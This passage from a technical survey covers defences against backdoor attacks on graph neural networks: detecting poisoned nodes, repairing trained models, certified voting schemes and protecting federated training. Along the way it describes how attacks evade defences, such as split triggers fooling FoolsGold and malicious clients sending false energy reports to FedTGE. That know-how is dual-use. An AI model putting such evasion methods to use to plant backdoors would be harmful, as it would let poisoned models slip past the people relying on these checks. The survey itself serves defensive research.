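| Outsiders influence labels and can attach nodes | RIGBD | Two training runs and a few seconds | Accuracy in each class; a short list proves nothing |
| Staff set all labels | DShield | Minutes | Two-class tasks and rare classes |
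| Outsiders influence labels and edit their own features | CoGBD | A reconstruction model and a final training run | Real fraud or border nodes among the candidates |
| Triggered inputs must get their correct class back | SimGuard | High on large graphs without a sparse approximation | New or templated accounts among the flagged nodes |
| Attackers may want several wrong answers | PRAETORIAN, or DShield if labels are correct | Minutes for DShield | Hubs, and targets with very few poisoned nodes |
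| A trusted clean graph is available | A2GBD as an experiment | An agent to train as well as the model | Whether its ranking finds planted triggers |
| Only one training run is possible | Early losses, as in LoSplit | Almost none | Whether the losses form two groups |

If there is time to run a second defence, it should rely on a different trace of the attack. RIGBD and CoGBD are a sensible pair when labels come from outside, because SPEAR evades RIGBD but not CoGBD. Running SimGuard after RIGBD adds less, because both depend on attached trigger nodes.

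Staff who can recheck labels can quickly test RIGBD's output by reviewing a sample of the nodes it flags. In a dirty-label attack most poisoned nodes have wrong labels, so a reviewer who checks 50 flagged nodes should find roughly 45 wrong labels if RIGBD performs as well as it did in its own tests. If nearly all 50 labels are right, RIGBD has either flagged unpoisoned nodes or found a clean-label attack, and the defender should not train against the flagged nodes until someone has looked for a shared pattern among them.

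The defender can also plant known triggers in a copy of the data, at the smallest budget an outsider could manage, and count how many the defence finds. This takes one extra run and tests the defence on the defender's own graph, where the number of neighbours per node, the class sizes and the similarity between neighbours may differ greatly from Cora's.

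## Repairing or shielding a model that is already trained

A company that downloads a GNN, or pays someone else to train one, may never see the training data, so it can't search the data for poison. It can repair the model by changing its weights until the trigger stops working. It can also shield the model, which leaves the weights unchanged and usually replaces each prediction with a vote over pieces of the input graph. Repairs don't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. Some voting schemes are provably effective, but only against small triggers.

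### Fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning continues training on clean data to try to remove the backdoor. In the toy classifier, clean data alone leave the backdoor's weight at $w = 2$. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would lower it. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, $w$ would take about 86,000 steps to fall to 1.3, where the single-node trigger stops working.

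Fine-tuning disturbs a backdoor somewhat more in a real model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Opt-GDBA in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* and found that 200 more rounds of clean training usually lowered its ASR by only a few points. The drop reached 14 to 32 points, however, with five-node triggers and 30% malicious clients. The extra training used the clean graphs of a whole federation, which is far more data than most buyers of a model have.

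Fine-pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean data, then fine-tunes the rest. It would work perfectly on the toy classifier if one neuron handled only the second feature, because that neuron would be inactive on clean data. A trigger made of ordinary edges is harder to isolate, since the neurons that respond to it probably also respond to real graph structure.

Yang and colleagues tested pruning against Opt-GDBA at three strengths. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent.

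| Dataset | No pruning | 10% pruned | 15% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN | 72, 90 | 69, 90 | 67, 85 | 57, 73 |
| COLLAB | 72, 80 | 71, 80 | 63, 75 | 57, 65 |
| PROTEINS | 72, 81 | 65, 72 | 61, 65 | 58, 54 |
| MUTAG | 73, 85 | 72, 82 | 65, 65 | 33, 0 |

The ASR falls substantially only where the model gets much worse. On MUTAG it falls to 0%, probably because pruning left a model that puts every graph in the smaller class. The test set has 42 graphs in one class and 21 in the other, so such a model would have an accuracy of exactly 33%.

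Distillation, which trains the backdoored model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, did no better. It lowered the ASR by at most six points on the six datasets. If fine-tuning barely weakens a backdoor, imitating the fine-tuned copy is unlikely to remove it.

### Recovering a trigger and unlearning it

Clean data don't activate the backdoor, so a more direct repair is to find a trigger that does and train the model to ignore it. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this for graph classifiers with a method called GCleaner, which relies on a working trigger making the model's outputs similar even for very different graphs. In the paper's tests, the average similarity between outputs in a backdoored model was 0.42 to 0.50 without the trigger and 0.79 to 0.91 with it. In a clean model, adding a trigger raised the similarity only from 0.37 to 0.42.

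GCleaner starts with a small set of clean graphs. GNNExplainer identifies the nodes in each graph that matter least to its prediction, and a generator replaces them with a trial trigger. Training adjusts the generator until graphs with the trial trigger all get similar outputs. The defender doesn't need to know the target class, or the real trigger's size or position. (As printed, the training objective has a sign error that would make the outputs less similar, so anyone who reimplements the method should check it.)

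The second stage makes a fine-tuned copy of the model, freezes it and uses it as a teacher. The original model $F$ then trains on

$$L_{\text{unlearn}} = \|F(G') - F(G)\|^2 + \|F(G) - F_{\text{teacher}}(G)\|^2$$

where $G$ is a clean graph and $G'$ is the same graph with the recovered trigger. The first term trains the model to give both graphs the same output. The model could also achieve this by ruining its output for the clean graph, and the second term prevents that by keeping the output close to the teacher's. The teacher may still contain the backdoor, but this does little harm because it only ever receives clean graphs. A further term compares which nodes the model relies on in $G$ and $G'$ at each layer.

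The tests covered four attacks, including GTA and the fixed subgraph, on Bitcoin transactions, COLLAB, the AIDS compounds and a set of graphs made from fingerprints. ASRs fell from between 77% and 100% to between 0% and 7%, and accuracy dropped by at most 2.7 percentage points. The defender had a set of clean graphs 3% the size of the dataset, which is about 35 graphs for Bitcoin and 150 for COLLAB. With only 1%, the ASR stayed below 10%.

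Repairing the AIDS model with graphs from an unrelated dataset, COLLAB or NCI1, still reduced the attack success rate to between 9% and 13%. Accuracy was only 88% to 93%, compared with about 95% after a repair with AIDS graphs. A buyer with no data from the seller's domain could therefore still try this repair.

The accuracy figures may be slightly too high. The clean graphs came from the test set, which is a fifth of the data, so 3% of the dataset is 15% of the test graphs. Unless the final scoring left them out, the repaired model was tested partly on graphs it had trained on.

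It is also unclear whether GCleaner finds the actual backdoor. On AIDS, the recovered triggers had ASRs of 80% to 100%, but the model's internal features for graphs with these triggers were only about 0.56 to 0.73 similar to those for graphs with the original triggers. When the method placed its trial triggers on random nodes instead of unimportant ones, the recovered triggers worked about as well, but unlearning them left the original attacks with ASRs of 15% to 31%. A pattern that fools the model may be an adversarial example that has little to do with the backdoor, and clean models have such patterns too. Recovering a working trigger therefore doesn't prove that the model was poisoned, and if that trigger stops working after unlearning, this doesn't prove that the model was repaired.

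GCleaner would have more difficulty with a model that has several target classes, because it searches for one pattern that makes all graphs look alike and would presumably find only the easiest trigger to recover.

### Searching for the edges that flip a prediction

Node classifiers have no equivalent of GCleaner that needs only the model's weights and a few clean examples. The two closest methods need the graph the model was trained on, so they suit a buyer who receives the suspect training data along with the model.

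*DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) searches for triggers with counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to the input that would have led to a different prediction. For a triggered node, removing the trigger should be one such change.

DMGNN looks for these changes by adding and deleting edges at random and training a second network to undo the damage. The network's loss is

$$L = -\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - f(\bar{G})_{\hat{y}}\right)\right] + L_d$$

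where $\bar{G}$ is the reconstructed graph, $\hat{y}$ is the label before reconstruction and $f(\bar{G})_{\hat{y}}$ is the suspect model's probability for that label. The first term is small when the reconstruction changes the prediction. $L_d$ is small when the reconstruction stays close to the real graph. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, and raising it to 0.5 cut accuracy on Cora by about two points.

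The method then identifies the target class by attaching patterns to nodes of other classes. A backdoor pattern should move all of these nodes to the same class, whereas an ordinary pattern should move fewer of them. A final search produces several candidate patterns for each poisoned node and deletes the one whose removal makes the model most confident in a class other than the target.

With 3% of the training set poisoned, DMGNN reduced the ASRs of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA from 86–96% to at most 2.5% on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points. Without DMGNN's counterfactual term, DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv was 72%, and without the final search, accuracy on Pubmed was more than 20% lower.

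DMGNN needs no clean data, but it works only against triggers made of edges, because it adds noise only to edges. Like RIGBD, it would probably miss SPEAR, and it could miss clean-label attacks, where removing the trigger may not change the label. It can also flag real edges, because a node near the border between two classes may change its label when it loses any one neighbour. Deleting the edge to that neighbour would damage the data.

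### Three checks for anomalous nodes and edges

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, propose MAD, which avoids the problem with correct labels by not looking for label changes at all. It trains two helper models on the suspect graph and then measures three quantities:

- the standard deviation of each node's feature values, which tends to be high in the output of a trigger generator
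- the distance between the learned representations of two linked nodes, which tends to be large where a trigger meets its victim
- the entropy of each node's predicted class probabilities, which is low when the model is unusually confident.

MAD deletes the 3% of nodes or edges with the most extreme values on each measure for Cora and Pubmed, and 1% for Flickr and OGB-arxiv. It reduced the attack success rates of GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and a clean-label version of UGBA from 79–100% to at most 3.8%, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

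Each check also worked fairly well alone against DPGBA, although the distance check left an ASR of about 15% on OGB-arxiv. The feature check's success is surprising because DPGBA evades autoencoder-based outlier detection. Evidently some detectors catch its triggers and others miss them, so a defender should run more than one kind of outlier check.

The comparison with rival methods is less informative, because all 48 figures that Zhao and colleagues give for RIGBD and DMGNN are identical to those in the DMGNN paper, which used a different poisoning budget. The results therefore don't show that MAD is better than either method. Ordinary outlier detection already reduced the clean-label attack's ASR to 6% or less on every dataset, so that attack is an easy test and BA-Logic would be a better one.

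MAD's thresholds need tuning for each dataset, and the paper chooses them by looking at the attack success rate. A real defender can't measure that rate, but could tune the thresholds on triggers they plant themselves.

The table compares the repairs. The figures come from different attacks and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Repair | Task | Clean data | Other access | ASR afterwards | Largest accuracy loss |
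|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% pruning | Graphs | Some, to find quiet neurons | Weights | 72–90% | 10 points |
| GCleaner | Graphs | 1–3% of the dataset | Weights | 0–7% with 3% | 2.7 points |
| DMGNN | Nodes | None | Model and suspect training graph | 0.5–2.5% | 3.4 points |
| MAD | Nodes | None | Suspect graph and retraining | 0–3.8% | 1.5 points |

GCleaner is the obvious first choice for a buyer who has only the weights and a few dozen clean graphs. A buyer of a node classifier should ask for the training graph as part of the purchase, because DMGNN and MAD both require it.

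### Votes over randomly thinned graphs

A defender can protect a model without finding the trigger. They make many reduced copies of the input graph, classify each one and take the most common label. If the trigger is small, most copies contain little or none of it, so it can't change many of the labels.

This also makes a certified defence possible. A certificate is a proof that no trigger below a stated size can change the vote's label for a particular graph, though it doesn't prove that the label is correct. It applies to both backdoored and clean models, because it assumes that the model gives the worst possible answer whenever a copy contains any part of the trigger.

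Zhang and colleagues, whose fixed-subgraph attack came out in 2021, adapted an image defence called randomised subsampling to graphs. A graph with $n$ nodes has $s = n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes. The defence makes 100 copies of the graph, each of which keeps a random 10% of the pairs as they are and removes any edges between the others. The model then classifies each copy.

Suppose a trigger changes $R$ pairs and each copy keeps $z$ pairs. The share of possible copies that contain none of the changed pairs is

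$$q = \binom{s-R}{z} \bigg/ \binom{s}{z}$$

These copies are the same as before, so their labels can't change. In the worst case, all the other copies switch to a wrong label. If the original label had a share $p$ of the votes, it keeps at least $p - (1 - q)$, which is still a majority if

$$q > 1.5 - p$$

The defender estimates $p$ from only 100 copies. The method uses a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, so roughly one certificate in a thousand could be wrong.

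This certifies only very small triggers. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the lower bound for $p$ is only 0.933, so $q$ must exceed 0.567. With 10% of the pairs kept, $q$ is at most $0.9^R$, which is 0.59 for five changed pairs and 0.53 for six. A three-node trigger changes at most three pairs, but a four-node trigger can change six, so the default settings never certify a four-node trigger, however large the graph. Keeping only 1% of the pairs could certify triggers of up to 11 nodes, but it would leave about 10 of the roughly 1,000 edges in an average Twitter graph.

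In practice, the vote sometimes stops much larger triggers. On Twitter, it lowered the ASR of a 13-node trigger by 39 points and accuracy by only 2. Each copy kept about 8 of the trigger's 78 node pairs, often too few to activate the backdoor. This protection is not guaranteed. When the trigger grew to 30% of an average graph, the vote lowered the ASR by less than one point.

The results are even worse for a model that is already trained. The 39-point drop came from a model trained on thinned graphs. When Zhang and colleagues applied the vote to an ordinary Twitter model, clean accuracy was 48%, about chance, and the ASR was 97%. The model had not been trained on such sparse graphs and probably put nearly all of them in the target class. A buyer would first have to fine-tune the model on thinned clean graphs.

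The certificate also covers only changes to edges, because a trigger that edits node features appears in full in every copy.

### Votes over separate subgraphs

Yang and colleagues divide each test graph into $T$ subgraphs that share no edges or node features, which avoids both the randomness and the restriction to edges. The method has four steps.

1. Assign every node to one of $T$ groups. A hash function turns the node's index into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same index, and the remainder after division by $T$ gives the group.
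2. Assign every edge to a group in the same way, using the indexes of its two ends joined together in a fixed order.
3. Build one subgraph for each group. It includes all the nodes of the original graph, but only the edges in its own group, and the features of nodes in other groups are set to 0.
4. Classify all $T$ subgraphs and return the most common label. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in the list of classes wins.

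The hash must not depend on the graph's edges or features, or an attacker could use them to control where parts of the trigger go.

Every edge and every node's features belong to exactly one subgraph. A change to one of them can therefore change at most one vote, and $m$ changes can change at most $m$ votes. Let $y$ be the winning label with $T_y$ votes and $z$ the runner-up with $T_z$. The worst case is that all $m$ votes move from $y$ to $z$, which leaves $T_y - m$ against $T_z + m$. Label $y$ still wins if

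$$T_y - m > T_z + m - \mathbb{1}[y < z]$$

The last term is 1 if $y$ comes before $z$ in the list, when a tie is enough, and 0 otherwise. The largest whole number $m$ that satisfies this is

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z + \mathbb{1}[y < z] - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose $T = 30$ and the votes split 24 to 6. If $y$ comes first, $m^*$ is $(18 + 1 - 1)/2 = 9$, because nine changes would produce a 15–15 tie, which $y$ wins. If $z$ comes first, the formula gives 8.5, which rounds down to 8. Yang and colleagues also prove that no larger bound is possible without more information about the model, because some classifier would misclassify the graph after one more change.

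#### What counts towards the limit

The limit of 8 or 9 applies to the number of changes, not the number of trigger nodes. A trigger that links four existing nodes to each other and edits their features can make 4 feature changes and 6 edge changes, and this total of 10 exceeds the limit for a 24–6 vote. The vote would have to be at least 25–5, or 26–4 if the runner-up comes first in the list. If the trigger only adds the six edges, 24–6 is enough.

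Many graphs have no features of their own, so developers use each node's number of neighbours instead. This can break the proof if they compute that number on the whole graph, because one new edge then also changes the features of both its ends and can affect three subgraphs. Computing the number separately within each subgraph avoids this.

The other problem is that the guarantee covers triggers placed on existing nodes, but not attacks such as BadImplant that attach new ones. Each subgraph includes every node, so a node that an attacker adds appears in all $T$ of them, without edges or features in most. If the model averages over nodes, the added node could change any of the $T$ votes. Removing from each subgraph the nodes that have neither edges nor features should help, as long as the new nodes don't change the indexes of the old ones.

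#### What the certified accuracy shows

Certified accuracy at size $m$ is the share of clean test graphs that the vote classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any $m$ changes. On BITCOIN, certified accuracy at $m = 13$ was 44% with 30 subgraphs and 58% with 50. The model's ordinary accuracy on whole graphs was 73%.

These figures seem good for so many changes, but the graphs are tiny. An average BITCOIN graph has 14.6 nodes and 14.2 edges, so the method divides about 29 items among the subgraphs. With 30 subgraphs, about 38% of them get no edges or features, and with 50, about 56% do. A graph's empty subgraphs are all identical, so the model gives them the same label.

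To be certified at $m = 13$ with 30 subgraphs, a graph needs at least 28 votes for its true class. An average graph has about 11 empty subgraphs, so it can reach 28 only if those also vote for its true class. If the model's label for an empty graph doesn't depend much on the number of nodes, most of the certified graphs must belong to one class. The BITCOIN test set is split equally between licit and illicit transactions, so a vote that always gave the same answer would have a certified accuracy of about 50%. The published figures are on either side of 50%. They don't prove that the vote is this uninformative, but a defender should check the certified accuracy of each class before relying on the vote.

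Certified accuracy was much lower than ordinary accuracy on MUTAG and PROTEINS because too few subgraph votes went to the correct class. The models had been trained only on whole graphs. Fine-tuning them on subgraphs of the honest clients' training graphs raised certified accuracy considerably on BITCOIN, MUTAG and PROTEINS, but lowered it on DD, COLLAB and Reddit-Multi-5k, whose graphs are larger. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble learning the same label for a large, dense graph and its small, sparse subgraphs.

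On all six datasets, the vote put none of the triggered graphs in the target class, giving a certified backdoor accuracy of 0. Despite the name, this doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks. It was measured on graphs made by the paper's own attack, Opt-GDBA, and a different trigger could do better.

The vote also gave 92% to 100% of these triggered graphs their correct label. It scored 100% on BITCOIN, MUTAG, PROTEINS and DD, which all have two classes. With two classes, a graph from outside the target class is labelled correctly whenever it isn't given the target label, so the 100% only repeats the earlier result that none of these graphs were given that label. The results on COLLAB (96%) and Reddit-Multi-5k (92%) are more informative, because a graph there can get a wrong label other than the target.

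### Shielding a model behind an interface

Some buyers can't see the weights because the model runs on the seller's servers and returns only predictions. *GraphProt* (2025) describes a defence these buyers can use for graph classifiers. It needs the input graph and a limited number of queries, but no clean data, fine-tuning or explanation tool.

GraphProt first tries to remove the trigger. It splits the graph's nodes into two clusters by their connections, and separately into two by their features, then deletes the nodes that are in the smaller cluster both times. It then samples several subgraphs from what remains and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions on them. One version samples nodes at random, another takes a node from each of many clusters so that the sample covers the whole graph, and a third also blanks out some of the features.

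Only the version with random sampling has a certificate. Suppose the defender draws $s$ nodes, with replacement, from a graph of $n$ nodes, and a trigger changes the features of $r$ existing nodes and the edges among them. A sample misses all $r$ nodes with probability $(1 - r/n)^s$. If the two leading labels have vote shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, then, apart from small rounding terms, the winner can't change as long as

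$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^s > 1 - \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}$$

In a 60-node graph with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, samples of 6 nodes protect against triggers on up to 4 nodes. Samples of 30 nodes would show the model much more of the graph, but they protect only against triggers on a single node. This limit counts nodes, so a complete four-node trigger counts as 4 instead of 10. A second theorem covers triggers that add new nodes.

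The certificate has two practical weaknesses. The vote shares are estimated from a finite number of queries, so certifying a graph with high confidence may take many more queries than classifying it. The theorems also assume that the samples come from the original graph, but the full method filters the graph first. A small trigger could change how the clusters form, and therefore which ordinary nodes the filter deletes. The proof doesn't cover this, so the guarantee applies only when the filter is off.

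AGNNCert, which Jiate Li and Binghui Wang presented at USENIX Security in 2025, also uses votes over separate subgraphs. It extends the deterministic guarantee to node classification and to attackers who add or delete nodes as well as change edges and features. It was designed to defend against changes to the input at test time. Adding a trigger is also such a change, and the bound doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

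| Defence | Tasks | Access needed | Changes covered by the proof | Certainty of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised subsampling | Graphs | Predictions, and training on thinned graphs in practice | Edges | 99.9% for each graph |
| Yang and colleagues' vote | Graphs | Predictions; fine-tuning helps with small graphs | Edges and features of existing nodes | Certain |
| GraphProt, random sampling | Graphs | Predictions only | New nodes, or edges and features of existing nodes | Depends on estimated vote shares |
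| AGNNCert | Nodes and graphs | Predictions | Edges, nodes and features | Certain |

AGNNCert has the broader guarantee and is the only one of the four that works on node classifiers. GraphProt suits a buyer who can only send queries to a graph classifier. *GraphProt* reports marginal losses of clean accuracy and ASRs similar to those of defences with access to the model's internals. With AGNNCert, the loss of clean accuracy depends on the number of subgraphs, because using more subgraphs allows a higher limit but leaves less of the graph in each. The buyer can measure the loss in accuracy for either method on a few hundred labelled graphs or nodes.

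A buyer who can't accept the loss can use a vote as an alarm instead. The model classifies the whole graph, and staff review the cases where the vote disagrees. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this would have caught every graph on which Opt-GDBA succeeded, because the model gave the whole graph the target label and the vote did not. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean graphs on which the two disagree. On graphs as small as BITCOIN's, 30 subgraphs would probably cause far too many false alarms. Five, with about six edges or sets of features each, would be a better starting point.

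## Defending federated training

In federated training, the server receives the clients' models but never their graphs. It can't prune dissimilar edges, look for outlying nodes or run RIGBD, because these defenses need the training data. Each client could run them on its own graph, but a malicious client won't, and an honest client may find nothing because the backdoor reaches it through the shared model.

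The server can still compare the models it receives or repair their average, and each client can repair the copy it downloads. Four defences designed for graphs use one or more of these methods, and they differ most in which parties must be trusted.

### Comparing the clients' updates

Many general defences for federated learning limit the influence of outliers by dropping the updates farthest from the rest or replacing the average with a median. This works when honest clients have similar data. But honest clients' graphs can differ in how their nodes connect as well as in features and labels, so an honest bank that serves students may send an update farther from the rest than a malicious bank with typical customers does.

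FoolsGold is based on the opposite assumption, that honest clients' updates differ from each other while attackers with a shared goal send similar ones. It therefore lowers the weight of clients whose updates are too alike. Split triggers can get around this. Suppose a model has four parameters and two attackers share a trigger, sending updates of (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.9, which looks suspicious. If each attacker has a separate trigger and the updates are (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 3), the similarity is 0.

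Xu and colleagues provided the first evidence on graphs when they tested FoolsGold in 2022. Their clients' data was unevenly distributed, as FoolsGold assumes, but FoolsGold stopped neither the centralised nor the distributed attack. On NCI1 and PROTEINS it had almost no effect. The centralised attack could even reach a higher ASR with FoolsGold than without it, while accuracy fell. This may be because a lone attacker resembles no other client, so its share of the average grows when FoolsGold lowers the weight of honest clients that resemble each other.

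Wan, Shi and colleagues (2025) later tested FoolsGold in *Energy-Based Backdoor Defense Against Federated Graph Learning*. They used five node-classification datasets, each divided among the clients in two ways, with random triggers and 30% of clients malicious. FoolsGold lowered the ASR in six of the ten tests and raised it in four, by at most 16 points in either direction.

In *Fend for Yourself!*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues found that FoolsGold's effectiveness depends on the attack. It cut UGBA's ASR from 87% to 7% on CiteSeer and from 95% to 5% on Amazon-Photo, a network of products that customers buy together, while accuracy fell by 7 and 11 points respectively. Attacks with random triggers kept an ASR of about 95% on both datasets. UGBA's learned triggers may have made the malicious updates more alike, but the tests don't show this directly.

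### Energies reported by each client

FedTGE, the defence that Wan and colleagues designed for node classifiers, asks each client for more evidence than its model. It uses a quantity called energy:

$$E(v) = -\log \sum_{y} \exp\left(f(v)_y\right)$$

Here $f(v)_y$ is the model's raw score for class $y$ at node $v$. A node has low energy when the model gives at least one class a high score. For example, scores of 4, 0 and 0 give an energy of −4.04, while scores of 1, 1 and 1 give −2.10. One round has five steps.

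1. Each client trains the model on its own graph as usual.
2. It makes altered copies of its nodes by changing edges and features at random. It then trains for ten more epochs so that real nodes get low energy and altered ones get high energy.
3. It sends the server its model and a list of its nodes' energies.
4. The server clusters the lists and drops the clients in the cluster with the higher average energy.
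5. It links the remaining clients whose lists have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and smooths the energies between linked clients. Clients with many links and low energy get more weight in the average.

The table gives ASRs in per cent for attacks that use random four-node triggers and 30% malicious clients. Wan and colleagues report the share of triggered nodes not classified as the target class, so the ASR is 100 minus their figure. The community split gives each client a group of closely linked nodes, which makes the clients' graphs less alike. The two Coauthor datasets link researchers who have published together.

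| Split and defence | Cora | Pubmed | Coauthor-CS | Coauthor-Physics | Amazon-Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, none | 81 | 96 | 80 | 84 | 95 |
| Random, FedTGE | 30 | 43 | 30 | 43 | 2 |
| Community, none | 75 | 94 | 60 | 60 | 33 |
| Community, FedTGE | 44 | 33 | 28 | 42 | 5 |

FedTGE helped on every dataset, but on four of the five the attack still succeeded at least a quarter of the time. Accuracy was at most 2.4 points below the undefended model's and sometimes well above it. FLTrust, an older method, did slightly better on Cora with the community split, with an attack success rate of 42% and an accuracy of 80%, compared with FedTGE's accuracy of 77%. Unlike FedTGE, FLTrust requires the server to have a small clean dataset to compare updates with.

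FedTGE doesn't need an honest majority, because it drops the higher-energy cluster, whatever its size. With half the clients malicious, the attack success rate against it was between 6% and 46%. The rate wasn't always lower with fewer attackers. On Coauthor-CS with the random split, it was 19% with half the clients malicious and 60% with a tenth. A small consortium that expects one bad member should therefore test that case separately.

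Almost all of FedTGE's benefit comes from using clustering to drop clients. On Pubmed, clustering alone left an ASR of 33%, the same as the full method, while reweighting alone left 81%. Replacing FedTGE's clustering algorithm with DBSCAN, another common one, raised the ASR to 75%.

### One round with ten clients

The toy classifier from earlier, whose backdoor works once the weight $w$ exceeds 1.3, shows what reweighting can achieve. Suppose eight honest clients return $w = 0$ in the first round and two malicious clients return $w = 2$. Plain averaging gives the malicious clients a 20% share of the average, so the shared model has $w = 0.4$.

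Under FedTGE, a client's share of the average is

$$I_k = \frac{d_k \exp(-E_k)}{\sum_l d_l \exp(-E_l)}$$

where $d_k$ is the client's number of links and $E_k$ summarises its energies after smoothing. (The published weights don't add up to 1, so this version divides by their total.)

Suppose the clustering step removes one malicious client but misses the other. The eight honest clients all link to each other and have an energy of −0.4. The remaining malicious client links to only two of them and has an energy of −0.2. Six honest clients then have 7 links and two have 8, which makes 58 in total. The malicious client's share is

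$$\frac{2e^{0.2}}{58e^{0.4} + 2e^{0.2}} \approx 2.7\%$$

The energies do little here, since the links alone would give 3.3%.

This defense depends on clients reporting their energies honestly. Each client computes its own, and the server can't check them without the client's graph. A malicious client could train a clean model on clean data, compute its energies, and send them with a backdoored model. If both malicious clients send lists that match the honest ones in direction but have an energy of −0.6, they pass the similarity test and get more weight than under plain averaging.

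| | Plain average | FedTGE, true reports | FedTGE, false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest clients' share | 80% | 97.3% | 76.6% |
| Malicious clients' share | 20% | 2.7% | 23.4% |
| Shared $w$ after one round | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Long-run $w$ if honest clients shrink it by 5% a round | 1.67 | 0.72 | 1.72 |

Even in the good case, a malicious share of 2.7% brings $w$ past 1.3 if honest training does not change $w$, though it takes 38 rounds instead of 5. A defence that just reduces an attacker's weight works only if honest training removes the rest of the backdoor.

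Wan and colleagues don't test what happens when clients send false reports. A server with a small trusted graph could avoid relying on these reports by computing the energies itself on that graph, although the clients would then depend on the quality of the server's data.

### Distilling the clients' models on clean graphs

MultiKD repairs the averaged model on the server. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on graph classifiers in *MULTIKD*. The clients send only their models, but the server needs some clean, labelled graphs and access to each client's individual model.

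In every round the server first averages the models as usual. It then treats the average as a student and every uploaded model as a teacher, including any malicious ones. All of them process the same clean graphs, and the student trains for ten epochs on

$$L = L_{\text{sup}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{rel}}$$

$L_{\text{sup}}$ is the usual loss on the true labels. $L_{\text{att}}$ compares attention maps, which score each node by the sum of its squared activations in a layer, so activations of 1 and 2 give a score of 5. The server standardises the maps so that only the relative importance of the nodes counts. $L_{\text{rel}}$ compares the student with each teacher on how similar the maps of their different layers are to each other. The student then becomes the next global model.

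In distillation, malicious teachers are supposed to be harmless because backdoored models behave normally on clean graphs, but for the same reason, clean graphs provide little information about the backdoor. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler form of distillation, and it barely weakened the Opt-GDBA attack.

MultiKD's reported results are far better. The tests had ten clients, five of which took part in each round, and the attackers poisoned half of their graphs. The clean data were 5% of the test set, or about 11 graphs for PROTEINS and 41 for NCI1. On PROTEINS, Opt-GDBA's ASR fell from 82% to 0.5%. The highest ASR across four datasets and four attacks was 8.6%, slightly above the 8% given in the abstract.

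Those tests used evenly divided data. With an uneven split, the ASR reached 9.7%, and accuracy under UGBA fell from 66% to 59%, more than the maximum loss of 5% stated in the abstract. With FedTGE, the ASR was 96% in the same test, although FedTGE was designed for node classification.

Some of MultiKD's ASRs are surprisingly low. Under Opt-GDBA on NCI1, the repaired model had an accuracy of 69% and an ASR of 0.1%. If its errors were spread evenly between the two classes, it would assign about 31% of clean non-target graphs to the target class, but it assigned almost none of the triggered ones to it. Either the model rarely predicts the target class, or the trigger now makes it less likely to do so. A defender should measure accuracy for each class before using the method, to find out which is true.

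It is also unclear how much the teachers contribute. Without $L_{\text{rel}}$ the ASR was between 26% and 43% on three datasets, and without $L_{\text{att}}$ it was between 14% and 18%, so the two terms work better together. But Zhang and colleagues don't report a version trained on the labels alone, which would show how well training on a few clean graphs works without the teachers. They also don't state the share of malicious clients or the running time. The server has to run every client's model on the clean graphs as well as train the student, so its computation grows with the number of clients in each round.

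### Cleaning the model at each client

Zhu and colleagues point out that server-side inspection conflicts with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Their defence, GBHinder, runs on the clients. The server only has to average the models, and the clients send nothing extra.

Ordinary training at honest clients isn't enough, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests three kinds of backdoor largely survived 200 rounds of it. GBHinder therefore gives each honest client a reference model, called the anchor, which starts each round as the client's own model from the last round it took part in. A new client trains its first anchor on its own data. The client then trains the downloaded model on

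$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{topo}}$$

$L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $L_{\text{topo}}$ keeps the representations of linked nodes similar. $L_{\text{align}}$ compares attention maps, with more weight on well-connected nodes. It matches each layer of the downloaded model to the preceding layer of the anchor, on the theory that message passing strengthens a backdoor's signal from layer to layer. Against Opt-GDBA on NCI1, this reduced the ASR to 6.5%, compared with 17% when each layer was matched to the same layer of the anchor. Matching layers three apart left the ASR at 48% and cut accuracy to 58%.

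The anchor also has to keep up with what other clients learn. After every epoch, the client mixes the anchor with the model in training, and keeps a share of the old anchor equal to

$$a = a_0\left(1 - e^{-\gamma\delta}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ measures how far the new model's output on randomly rewired graphs is from the anchor's output on the originals. With the default settings, $a_0 = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 10$, a stable model with $\delta = 0.02$ replaces all but 16% of the old anchor, while a model with $\delta = 0.3$ leaves 86% of it in place. This step matters most when the clients' data differ. Removing it raised the ASR on NCI1 from 9% to 42% with very uneven data, but only from 6% to 13% with nearly even data.

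The defense's weak point is that it uses the client's last model as the anchor. If cleaning fails in one round, the client has a backdoored anchor when it tries again in the next.

#### Results and cost

The main tests had ten clients, two of them malicious, and covered four attacks on four graph-classification datasets. The attack success rate was between 2% and 10% in every case. Accuracy was at most 2.8 points below that of an undefended model with no attack.

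GBHinder did less well in other tests, where the ASR reached 11% with uneven data, 14% with more clients and 15% on node classifiers. Zhu and colleagues also built a defence-aware version of UGBA that trains its triggers against $L_{\text{align}}$, which reached an ASR of 19% on DD and 12% on NCI1. These are still large improvements, but the claim that GBHinder keeps the ASR below 10% holds only for the main tests.

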